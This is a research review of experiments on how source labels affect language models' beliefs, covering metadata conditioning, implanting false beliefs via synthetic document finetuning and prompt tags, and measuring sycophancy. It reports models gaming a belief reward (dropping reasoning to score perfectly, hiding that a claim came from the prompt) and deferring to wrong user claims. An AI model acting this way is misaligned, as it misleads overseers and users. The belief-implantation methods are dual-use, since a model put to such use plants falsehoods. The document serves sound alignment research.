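The training gives the model no reason to disbelieve anything. In both methods, the target is the answer from the document followed by the document's label, so the model gets credit for asserting the claim and citing its source, but never for saying that the source is wrong. The experiment by Khalifa and colleagues couldn't have tested whether a model would disbelieve a source, because each fact appeared in only one document and no two sources disagreed.

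Researchers would need tests of belief like those of Slocum and colleagues to find out whether a model disbelieves a claim it can attribute to a source. Treating a citation as a sign of truth is also risky. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to produce false tags, which would make invented claims seem credible.

### What happened to truthfulness

Most of these experiments measured general test scores, text prediction, tone, local knowledge or citation accuracy rather than truthfulness. Gao and colleagues included TruthfulQA among their ten tests, and their results on it are the best evidence here on whether labelled training alone makes a model more truthful. The scores below are for questions asked without a web address. DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4 are collections of web pages.

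| Parameters and training text | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |

Labels raised the score at 1.6 billion parameters on all three collections and lowered it slightly at every other size. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so only the gain on C4 is clearly larger than what chance often produces. More informative labels did not give higher scores. At 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM, labelling with full page addresses gave a score of 35.6 per cent, while labelling with random strings gave 37.9.

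A high TruthfulQA score is also hard to interpret for models this small. The ordinary model's score fell from 39.1 to 35.2 per cent during training, while its average on the ten tests rose from 48.7 to 55.7. In the comparison of training schedules, the model with the best TruthfulQA score, 41.0, was trained without the cooldown and did badly on most of the other tests.

Mo and colleagues report a much larger improvement. One of their models answered 88 per cent of TruthfulQA questions correctly when trained with tags, compared with 63 per cent after the same training without them. But TruthfulQA was part of the training data, and the tags also raised that model's accuracy on questions about TOFU's invented authors from 55 to 97 per cent. The tags therefore helped the model learn its training material, whether or not the material was true.

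There is no good evidence yet that source labels make a model more truthful, and little evidence that they make it less so. A direct test would need training data in which sources contradict each other. *The SMeL Test (2025)* puts such sources in a prompt instead. It gives a model documents labelled with their web addresses and asks questions on which a good source and a poor one disagree. A training version would use invented facts, so that the model couldn't already know the answers. One site would usually be right and another often wrong, and the less reliable site's claims would be copied more widely. The data would also need to include measurements for some of the claims, because otherwise the model couldn't learn from it which site to trust.

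To check that any benefit came from knowing the source, researchers would then train three models on the same text: one with the correct labels, one with no labels, and one with the labels shuffled among the documents. The main questions would be about disputed claims for which the training data contained no measurement. Some should be about claims that the usually reliable site got wrong and that other evidence in the data contradicted, so that a model couldn't succeed by always siding with one site. For conflicts within a prompt, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models (2026)* similarly recommends counting both the cases where a model correctly switches to a new source and those where it switches without good reason.

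The most informative questions would have no source label. If the model trained with correct labels did better only when the question included the reliable site's address, it would have learned what that site tends to write. If it also did better when just asked what was true, the labels would have helped it decide which claims to believe.

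## Does a model believe a document less when its label calls it unreliable or false?

Two early experiments come close to this kind of test. In each, researchers finetuned a model on text from a reliable source and an unreliable one, then asked it questions that named neither source.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with random strings. A typical training sentence was "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the source label and "xyz" is defined as a stand-in for Cleopatra. One random string labelled the reliable source and another labelled the unreliable one, so the model knew nothing about either before training.

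In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions from both sources and, as separate examples, questions and answers about the same people. If the reliable source defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "queen". If the unreliable source defined abc as Socrates, the answers about abc were true of someone else, such as a person who had lived in Britain. The model could therefore predict the answers better by using the reliable source's definitions and ignoring the unreliable source's.

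In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model definitions linking new strings to new people, again from both sources but without questions or answers. When they asked about these people, the model's answers matched the definition more often if it had come from the reliable source.

This difference shows that the first stage had changed how much the model absorbed from each source. A definition now had more effect on later answers if it carried the label of the source that had been right before. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, because there were no answers to predict. The model also learned to predict the words of both sources' definitions equally well, so it hadn't just memorised one set better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn that the training wasn't designed to teach.

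Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 runs. The gap was larger when they asked directly for a name, as in "What is the name of xyz?" But on that question the model did even better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source. They are unsure why. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than it learned to trust the reliable one. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable source than with the new one.

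The gap also depended on how consistently the labels predicted reliability. When each source was right half the time, the model treated them the same. When the reliable source was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable source 5 per cent, the labels outweighed the evidence about particular people, and the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones.

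The model may not have done this by remembering which source gave each definition. When it read a question about xyz, probes on its activations could not identify which source had defined xyz. They could when the definitions put xyz before the label, so the mechanism may vary. One explanation is that the first stage changed the effect of each training update. Before the second stage began, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the update a new definition would cause with the updates that would improve answers about the same person. These updates pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable label. The researchers don't know what causes this alignment.

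### TechNews and BusinessNews

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested source reliability with 60 invented chatbots. Two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no source, which served as an answer key. The researchers varied how often TechNews agreed with the key, and BusinessNews agreed with it the rest of the time. They then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots did.

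| How often TechNews matched the answer key | How often the model sided with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

With no other evidence, the best policy is always to side with the more reliable source, and the model nearly did so even when TechNews was wrong a quarter of the time. But the answer key consisted of descriptions without a source, so the model could have learned that such descriptions repeat TechNews, rather than that TechNews is more reliable about chatbots. The model also only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it behave as the more reliable source had described were inconclusive.

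*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains both results as the model inferring a source's reliability from how well its claims fit the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a source that repeats conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could therefore look reliable if enough other text agrees with it.

Random labels have no meaning until training gives them one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also skipped the first stage and trained the model on new definitions that used words it already understood, "is" or "is not", as labels. The "is" definitions had more effect than the "is not" definitions on questions about names, but not on questions about attributes such as the country where a person had lived. Negation therefore only partly kept the model from treating a definition as true, even in a sentence of a few words.

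### How to implant a false belief

Slocum and colleagues tested labels on longer and more persuasive text. They used synthetic document finetuning, a method for implanting a chosen claim in a model. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises many examples of each. Finally, the researchers finetune a chatbot on these documents.

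In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a short marker that the model was not trained to predict. The marker and the web pages made the model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in four categories:

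- Egregious claims contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- Subtle claims sound plausible to a non-expert, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Claims about events before the model's training data ends contradict something it may have read, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022.
- Claims about later events contradict nothing in its training data, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

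The implanted beliefs, except for some egregious ones, did well on all three measures of belief depth: use in related tasks, resistance to challenge, and internal representation. Telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false only slightly weakened them. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference. Its reasoning about cakes included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but it still settled on 450°F.

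The internal evidence was more mixed. A truth probe trained on ordinary facts classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a model implanted with many claims, some true and some false. These probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible false ones. Even where they succeeded, the probes may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief, because those documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

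Slocum and colleagues also looked for the effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found. They rewrote the documents to cite real and credible people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. This made no noticeable difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

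### Documents marked as false

The most direct test put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. One version said the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the claims and pointed out which parts were false. Another called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. When Slocum and colleagues showed the model a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified the disclaimer and the content as false. But finetuning on the same documents changed what it believed.

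The training objective may explain this. Finetuning trains the model to predict the words of the documents, and every document with a disclaimer goes on to treat the claim as true. A model that has absorbed the idea that cakes bake at 450°F will predict thousands of these documents well. Remembering that the idea is false wouldn't improve its predictions, because no later text depends on that. This doesn't explain why the disclaimers worked better against egregious claims. Perhaps the model can more easily treat documents as fiction when they contradict something it knows well, and the disclaimer encourages it to do so.

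An instruction to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on conversations that opened by stating the claims, calling them false, and telling the model to act as if they were true. When they removed this opening for the test, the model did not believe the claims. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, where it prevented belief in egregious claims but weakened belief in the others only on some tests.

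Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Another possibility is that the opening contained the claims, so the model could copy them without storing them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the claims but gave little protection.

Models can also give too little weight to a warning in their prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a predictor's answer and a statement of how reliable the predictor was. A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time provides no information, and one that is never right rules out the answer it chose. In both cases, the models' answers shifted substantially towards the predictor's. So even a model that applied a disclaimer perfectly during training might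 underuse the same information when answering.

### Teaching a model to believe whatever is in a tag

Researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example that it is not in a test, to see how it would behave if that were true. Synthetic document finetuning can do this, but each new claim needs a new round of training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a particular tag.

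Each training example began with a claim inside the tag, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. The model had to predict only the document. Sutradhar and Roger included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, so that the model would behave normally in those cases. They tested the model on claims that were not in the training examples.

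On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief in unseen claims rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000. After the first 100 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. Adding more documents about the same claims raised belief less. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, belief rose from 0.44 with one document per claim to 0.56 with 100, and only to 0.57 with 500.

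Some of these answers mentioned that the claim came from the prompt, which suggests that the model was reporting it rather than believing it. Without those answers, belief was about 0.54 after 100 training claims and 0.76 after 4,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, so Sutradhar and Roger also tested false claims from two public datasets. By the same measure, belief in these claims rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6.

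When answering questions about a claim's consequences, the model used most kinds of tagged claim nearly as often as models finetuned on that one claim, but it abandoned claims more easily when challenged. In one test, a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The model still held the claim at the end of 47 per cent of conversations, less often than models finetuned on a single claim but more often than the untrained model, which did so in 0.6 per cent.

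The model can't have learned the unseen claims from its training documents. Instead, it learned that the text after the tag treats whatever the tag contains as true. Following this rule is close to conditioning on a writer who accepts the claim, and it is hard to tell from belief if the answers never mention the tag. In a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, most of the apparent belief consisted of following the tag. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it acted on about 90 per cent of unseen claims, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

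Tying false claims to tags has the advantage of limiting how credulous the model becomes about unrelated things. When asked whether invented things such as the mineral "orrenite" were real, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, and models finetuned on a single false claim gave it 0.343. The model trained with tags gave it 0.116, even though its training data covered far more false claims.

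However, this separation depended on the learning rate. At the rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, training raised belief only when the claim was in the tag. At two or four times that rate, the model also came to believe false claims without the tag.

### Training against the measure of belief

To stop the model from citing the tag, Sutradhar and Roger added a reinforcement learning stage. A second model read each response, including the reasoning written before the answer. The response earned a reward if it treated the claim as true and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source.

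This is nearly the same test that they use to measure belief, so a high score could mean that the model believes the claim more, or only that it has learned not to say where the claim came from. Before the extra training, a response that cited the prompt was useful evidence that the model was following an instruction. The training rewarded responses that didn't cite the prompt, so a missing citation afterwards is much weaker evidence that the model isn't following an instruction.

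Their failed attempts show that the belief score can differ greatly from what the model believes. An early version of the reward gave credit for indirect mentions of the prompt. Measured belief reached 0.95, but when asked directly about unseen claims, the model cited the prompt in 78 to 93 per cent of the answers that counted as belief. In another run, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning and scored a perfect 1.0.

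On a test that training had not directly targeted, the final version held the claim through both rebuttals in 55 per cent of conversations, up from 47. But it did slightly worse on questions that took the true fact for granted, so the evidence that its beliefs deepened is weak.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the model's middle layers into words and counted those related to falsehood, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". Just after a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words among the ten words most strongly indicated. The model trained with tags averaged 0.013, about the same as for a true claim.

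This fits the view that the trained model no longer registers the claim as false, but two other results make that view less convincing. Training also cut the count for false statements in the prompt but outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the signal had become weaker in general. And before reinforcement learning, the count for a claim was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how often the model defended that claim under pressure.

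### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most clearly in what the label helped the model predict.

| Experiment | Training claims that gave the label its meaning | What the label helped to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | About 2,000 definitions, each with questions and answers | Whether the answers would fit the definition | Small difference between sources |
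| Berglund and colleagues | 40 chatbots with an answer key | Which description the key would repeat | Model nearly always sided with the better source |
| Slocum and colleagues, disclaimers | None | Nothing about whether other text would contradict the claim | Weaker belief in egregious claims only |
| Sutradhar and Roger | 100 to 10,000 claims | What the next document would treat as true | Strong but less robust belief in unseen claims |

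In three of the experiments, the model could predict other text better by learning what the label meant, and it had many examples to learn from. With the disclaimers, each model was finetuned on one claim, and every synthetic document carried the same kind of warning. The model was never shown that a claim with a disclaimer was false, or that one without a disclaimer was true. It could use only what it had already learned about the words in the disclaimer, and finetuning didn't train it to apply that knowledge.

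This also explains why changing the people and institutions in the documents made so little difference. Llama had presumably learned during pretraining that some institutions are more reliable than others. But the finetuning documents all agreed, so the model could learn from all of them without favoring reliable sources over unreliable ones.

The comparison isn't controlled, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used short definitions of meaningless strings that the model had no earlier beliefs about, while Slocum and colleagues used thousands of detailed documents to overturn things it already knew. That much repetition might overwhelm even a label whose meaning the model had learned well. To find out, researchers could finetune a model on documents about a thousand claims, half of them with disclaimers, and include separate text that contradicts only the claims with disclaimers. They could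 then add documents about new claims, with and without disclaimers, and ask the model about those claims without mentioning the documents.

### What a label needs in order to work

Developers who want a model to discount unreliable documents therefore can't rely only on a warning at the top of each one. They also need training examples in which heeding the warning improves the model's predictions, such as corrections, measurements or the results of running a program. Ordinary training data might provide some of this evidence for web addresses, since many pages share an address and other pages confirm or contradict them. But the effect was small even in a dataset designed to make reliability obvious, so there is little reason to expect a large one on the web, where the signs are much less clear.

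The Scientist AI design goes further than a disclaimer by rewriting each claim as a record of what somebody said. But the results with disclaimers suggest a risk in approximating this design by finetuning an existing model on rewritten documents. Learning to predict the quoted words could lead the model to believe the claims, even though every record is accurate. Asking the model about the claims without mentioning a source would show whether this had happened.

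Labels that work create a different risk, because once a model has learned to trust a label, a false claim that carries it can do more harm than the same claim unlabeled. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model learned the trusted source's errors even though the training data included answers that contradicted them. Developers would have to check a trusted source's individual claims as well as its overall record, especially if outsiders could publish under its name.

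## Does marking who said something make a model less sycophantic?

Conversations contain source labels too. The words "I think" mark a claim as the user's, and "according to this report" marks it as a document's. Users are often right, so a model should move its answer towards what they say as far as the evidence warrants. Sycophancy means moving further than that, so counting how often a model agrees isn't enough to measure it.

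Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own. It gets 50 right when users assert a wrong answer to every question, and 95 when they assert the right one. A test that used only wrong assertions would measure the loss of 30 correct answers but not the gain of 15, so a model that ignored users' assertions entirely would get the best score.

Whether listening is worthwhile depends on how often users are right.

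| Model | Alone | User wrong | User right | Users right 60% of the time | Users right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The model above | 80 | 50 | 95 | 77 | 90.5 |
| Repeats the user | 80 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 90 |

If users are right with probability r, the model above scores 95r + 50(1 − r), which exceeds 80 when r is more than two thirds. Kawada and Kellis prove the general rule. If G is the model's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a right claim and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one, then listening helps when

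r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

provided that right claims help more than wrong ones. In their arithmetic tests, this threshold rose with the model's own ability. On problems a model could almost never solve, even a wrong suggestion close to the truth raised its accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 per cent. On problems it always solved alone, the same kind of suggestion lowered its accuracy to 40.8 per cent. The same users can therefore help a model on hard questions and harm it on easy ones.

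A better model would compare its own confidence with the user's reliability. Suppose a user is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If the model is 99 per cent sure of "yes" and the user says "no", the odds still favour "yes" by 11 to 1. If the model is only 60 per cent sure, the odds favour "no" by 6 to 1, and it should change its answer.

### What benchmarks count

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy, and a change from wrong to right progressive sycophancy. It focuses on the regressive kind because the progressive kind is not clearly an error. A rate that combines the two can be misleading. According to *PARROT* (2025), the SycEval benchmark reported an overall sycophancy rate near 58 per cent, but most of those changes were from wrong to right. Such changes don't prove good judgment, since a model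 that gives in to everyone will also accept right claims. Comparing the two rates shows whether a model accepts right claims more readily than wrong ones.

Two baselines are also necessary, one for agreement by chance and one for instability in the model's answers. If the model in the example makes its 20 mistakes on four-option questions, and users name wrong options at random, about 7 of those mistakes will match the user's. A model may also answer differently when someone simply asks again.

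Even with these corrections, no single number covers everything researchers call sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses one test from a set called Syco-bench to measure how often a model sides with the user over the user's friend, and another to measure how far the model's position follows the user's. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between Syco-bench's tests.

### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

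To weigh a user's opinion, a model first has to represent it as the user's opinion. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this by turning 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 kinds of question. One kind has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Another kind has the same form but is about a third person's belief.

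The 15 models in this first version of the study acknowledged false beliefs 54.4 per cent of the time in the first person and about 80.7 per cent in the third. The version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025 covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models (GPT-4o and later) were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, but only 1.6 per cent less likely for third-person beliefs. For older models, the figures were 38.6 and 15.5 per cent.

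In this failure, the model corrects the user's false claim when the user only asked for a report of it. This is the opposite of sycophancy, in which the model adopts the claim. The model has answered a question about an attributed claim with an asserted one. Correction is often welcome, but a psychiatrist taking notes needs a record of what the patient believes.

The newer models could tell true statements from false ones about 91 per cent of the time, so the models didn't lack the relevant facts. They also seem able to report beliefs. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models the first-person questions with 18 expressions in place of "believe". With "believe", the models confirmed true beliefs more often than false ones by an average of 28 percentage points. The average gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember",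 and it reversed to −14 with "seriously doubt". That is what one would expect if the models were judging whether the user's attitude was justified, because doubting a false claim is reasonable.

Telling the models not to check facts raised their confirmation of false beliefs from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models confuse reporting the belief with checking the claim.

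People rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so a model might reasonably take the question as a request to check the claim. "Does Mary believe it?" is a more natural question, which may explain part of the difference between the first- and third-person results. Still, the results show that a low rate of agreement with users doesn't establish that a model handles their beliefs well. A fair test would require the model to say both what the user believes and what is true, with different answers when the user is wrong.

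### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Some sentences can be true but make no sense as assertions. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed this out in 1942 about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It may be raining without the speaker believing it. But someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence contradicts that. There is no conflict if the speaker is only reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet.

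Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used this paradox to test whether 12 models consider what a speaker is doing with a sentence. They wrote 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and had a character, Robin, add "but I don't believe that." Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

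The context mattered much more. When Robin read the claim from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. For an ordinary sentence in the same classroom scene, it rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The models can therefore distinguish between asserting something and merely saying the words.

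Zheng and colleagues then asked whether this judgment comes from reasoning about the speaker. For each of 12 situations Robin might be in, they had each model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and had it rate how likely each situation was. If a model works out what a sentence means from what a speaker would say, the second set of ratings should follow from the first.

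Usually it didn't. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a claim p is true but doesn't believe it, like someone who has read the safety report on a glass skywalk and still expects to fall. Most of the models rated Robin as unlikely to say "p, but I don't believe that" in this situation, yet considered the situation possible when told she had said it. With reasoning on, models accepted as possible between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which their ratings implied she would not say the sentence, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted 2 to 34 per cent.

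Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences instead of deriving it from what assertion requires. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, though that reasoning may not reflect how they reached the answer. The models' second set of answers isn't clearly wrong, because some philosophers would allow Robin to make the skywalk statement, but it is inconsistent with the first. This matters for sycophancy because the weight a claim deserves depends on what would have led this speaker to make it, and a model can recognise "I think" as an expression of belief without working that out.

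### The same claim from different speakers

Researchers test how much the speaker matters by keeping a claim the same and changing only who makes it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) preceded multiple-choice questions with an opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always named a wrong option. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters each agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Agreement fell consistently when "They believe" replaced "I believe".

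Another result counts against interpreting this as better judgment. Wang and colleagues also had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate student or an expert such as a professor. This changed no model's agreement rate by more than 4.4 percentage points. The models responded to whether the speaker was the user, but hardly to how much the speaker was likely to know, even though a professor's opinion is normally better evidence than a beginner's. The models were small, and some had little or no training as chatbots, so larger ones may use this information better.

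In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models with right claims as well as wrong ones, using questions on common sense and school mathematics. They wrote 13 versions of each prompt. One contains only the question. Four add a single claim, right or wrong, from either the user or a document. The other eight contain one claim from each source, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. User and document claims use the same templates.

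In 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, a right claim improved a model's odds of answering correctly more when it came from a document. With a single source, the averages were:

| | Claim from the user | Claim from a document |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against a wrong claim | 41% | 31% |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one claimed | 87% | 90% |

Models accepted a claim more often when it was attributed to a document instead of the user, whether it was right or wrong, and the effect was larger for wrong claims. Post-training strengthened this preference for documents, and in the Llama family it reversed an earlier preference for users. A model that defers less to users may still defer to documents, and a test of sycophancy towards users alone would miss this.

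The preference for documents nearly vanished when GPT-4o wrote more detailed claims to suit each question. Both sources also became more persuasive relative to the model's own knowledge. A plausible explanation can apparently outweigh the label showing its source.

Documents influence models most where authority matters. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering legal questions tended to follow authoritative but false sources over what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more. But on medical questions, verified sources reliably improved their answers.

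Even a single user can change a claim's apparent source. Kawada and Kellis gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems, introduced either by "my calculator showed" or by "I believe the answer is". All nine accepted the wrong answer more often when it was attributed to a calculator, by a median of 17.6 percentage points. Calculators are better at arithmetic than people, so giving them more weight is sensible, but the models had only the user's word that one had been used.

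### Right and wrong claims under each remedy

One remedy is to restate a user's opinion as a third party's before the model answers. Wang and colleagues tested this only on wrong claims, and their results suggest that it reduces agreement with them. If "they believe" makes the model give any opinion less weight, the model will also reject useful corrections more often. The choice of source matters too, because attributing the opinion to a document would probably make the problem worse.

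Another approach is to turn the opinion into a question. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which doing so substantially changed measured sycophancy. But a question is weaker evidence than an assertion. Somebody who says that cakes bake at 450°F presumably has some reason to think so, while somebody who asks whether they do may have no opinion. The model's answer should therefore change somewhat, and judging whether it changes too much would require the same comparison with correct claims.

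Training can directly target the speaker's influence. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues finetuned models on simple generated examples in which a user's stated opinion was unrelated to the right answer. According to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), this reduced sycophancy in models that had been willing to agree with plainly false arithmetic. In data like this, a user is as likely to assert a claim when it is false as when it is true, so the opinion provides no evidence and the best policy is to ignore it. A model that learned this perfectly would score 80 in all three conditions of the opening example. It would no longer be sycophantic, but it would also stop accepting corrections.

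To measure both effects, Li and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B either on questions without any claims or on all 13 versions of the prompt, in which right and wrong claims are equally common. The table gives each finetuned model's accuracy on test questions.

| Training | No claim | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 96.7% | 10.7% |
| Questions only | 76.1% | 96.7% | 21.4% |
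| Questions with right and wrong claims | 74.6% | 89.6% | 51.7% |

Compared with training on questions alone, training with claims more than doubled accuracy after wrong claims and lowered it by 7 points after right ones. On these figures, training with claims is better unless claims are right more than about 81 per cent of the time. For Llama3-8B, the threshold is 79 per cent. Qwen became more selective after finetuning but also harder to correct. It replaced its own wrong answers with right ones from the prompt 65 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent before finetuning.

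A plain instruction had a smaller drawback. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, to rely only on its own knowledge, it kept its right answers against wrong claims 56.5 per cent of the time, up from 45.3 per cent without the instruction. They report that it accepted right claims no less often. Telling it to rely only on the user lowered the rate of keeping right answers to 33.2 per cent.

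Researchers can also change a model's internal computations. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations as it answers, while *A Few Bad Neurons* adjusts a small number of neurons. This adjustment made two Gemma 2 models less likely to give sycophantic answers on several sets of questions. The tests the paper describes measure whether the models side with users and prefer agreeable answers, so they don't show whether the models still accepted good corrections.

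*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) tests steering by having the user object after the model has answered a question correctly. This test can show whether the model abandons right answers, but not whether it corrects wrong ones. The paper's other tests cover flattery and adopting the user's view of a situation. Steering that made a model ignore factual objections could do well on all of these tests. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes this risk. Until researchers also report results for cases where the user is right, a lower sycophancy score after steering is hard to interpret.

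### Does the belief change, or only the answer?

A model that gives in to a user may have been persuaded, or it may be saying what the user wants without changing its belief. Tran studied this by separating whether a user's reply challenges the model from whether it names an answer. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

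| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong, names no other | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Challenges and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Challenges and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the right answers lost when the user named the right one are scoring errors.)

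When the user named the right answer, the model corrected 70 per cent of its mistakes, but when the user named a wrong one, it abandoned 65 per cent of its right answers, so it barely distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. It did better when the user also challenged it, accepting 80 per cent of the right suggestions and 25 per cent of the wrong ones. Objecting without offering an alternative mostly made its answers worse, so tests that use only "Are you sure?" measure instability as much as deference. Hedging didn't reduce the influence of a named answer. "I think it's" followed by the right answer worked about as well as stating it outright.

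Tran also measured the model's confidence in four ways. One was to ask whether its current answer was true and record the probability it gave to "true". On the 30 questions where the model gave up a right answer after a challenge and a wrong suggestion, this probability fell by 0.845 on average. The model had switched to the user's answer but rated it as probably false when asked, so its belief seems not to have changed.

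The other three measures complicate this. The model's stated confidence fell after every kind of reply, including replies that agreed with it or corrected it. The probability of the words in its answer often rose. The last measure was a probe trained to recognise right first answers from the model's activations. The probe's score rose when the model adopted the right answer, but also when the model stuck to a wrong one, so after the user's reply it tracked the answer the model settled on more than the truth. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, this pattern held clearly for only two of the six models. Conclusions about whether the model was persuaded can therefore depend on which of the four measures a researcher uses.

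A model can also repeat a mistake consistently but drop it when given another answer. When Tran asked again, the model repeated 67 of its 81 wrong answers and changed the other 14 without correcting any. Asking in a fresh conversation didn't correct any either. Judged by this consistency, the model believed most of its wrong answers. Yet naming the right answer in a later turn corrected 75 to 95 per cent of the 81, depending on the wording. A sentence retrieved from a reference document also worked if it contained the answer, but rarely otherwise. Since the model adopted wrong suggestions almost as readily, it was probably often copying rather than reconsidering.

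Wang and colleagues looked for where in the model a user's opinion takes effect. They applied the model's final output step to each intermediate layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the model came to favour the right answer if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer if it did.

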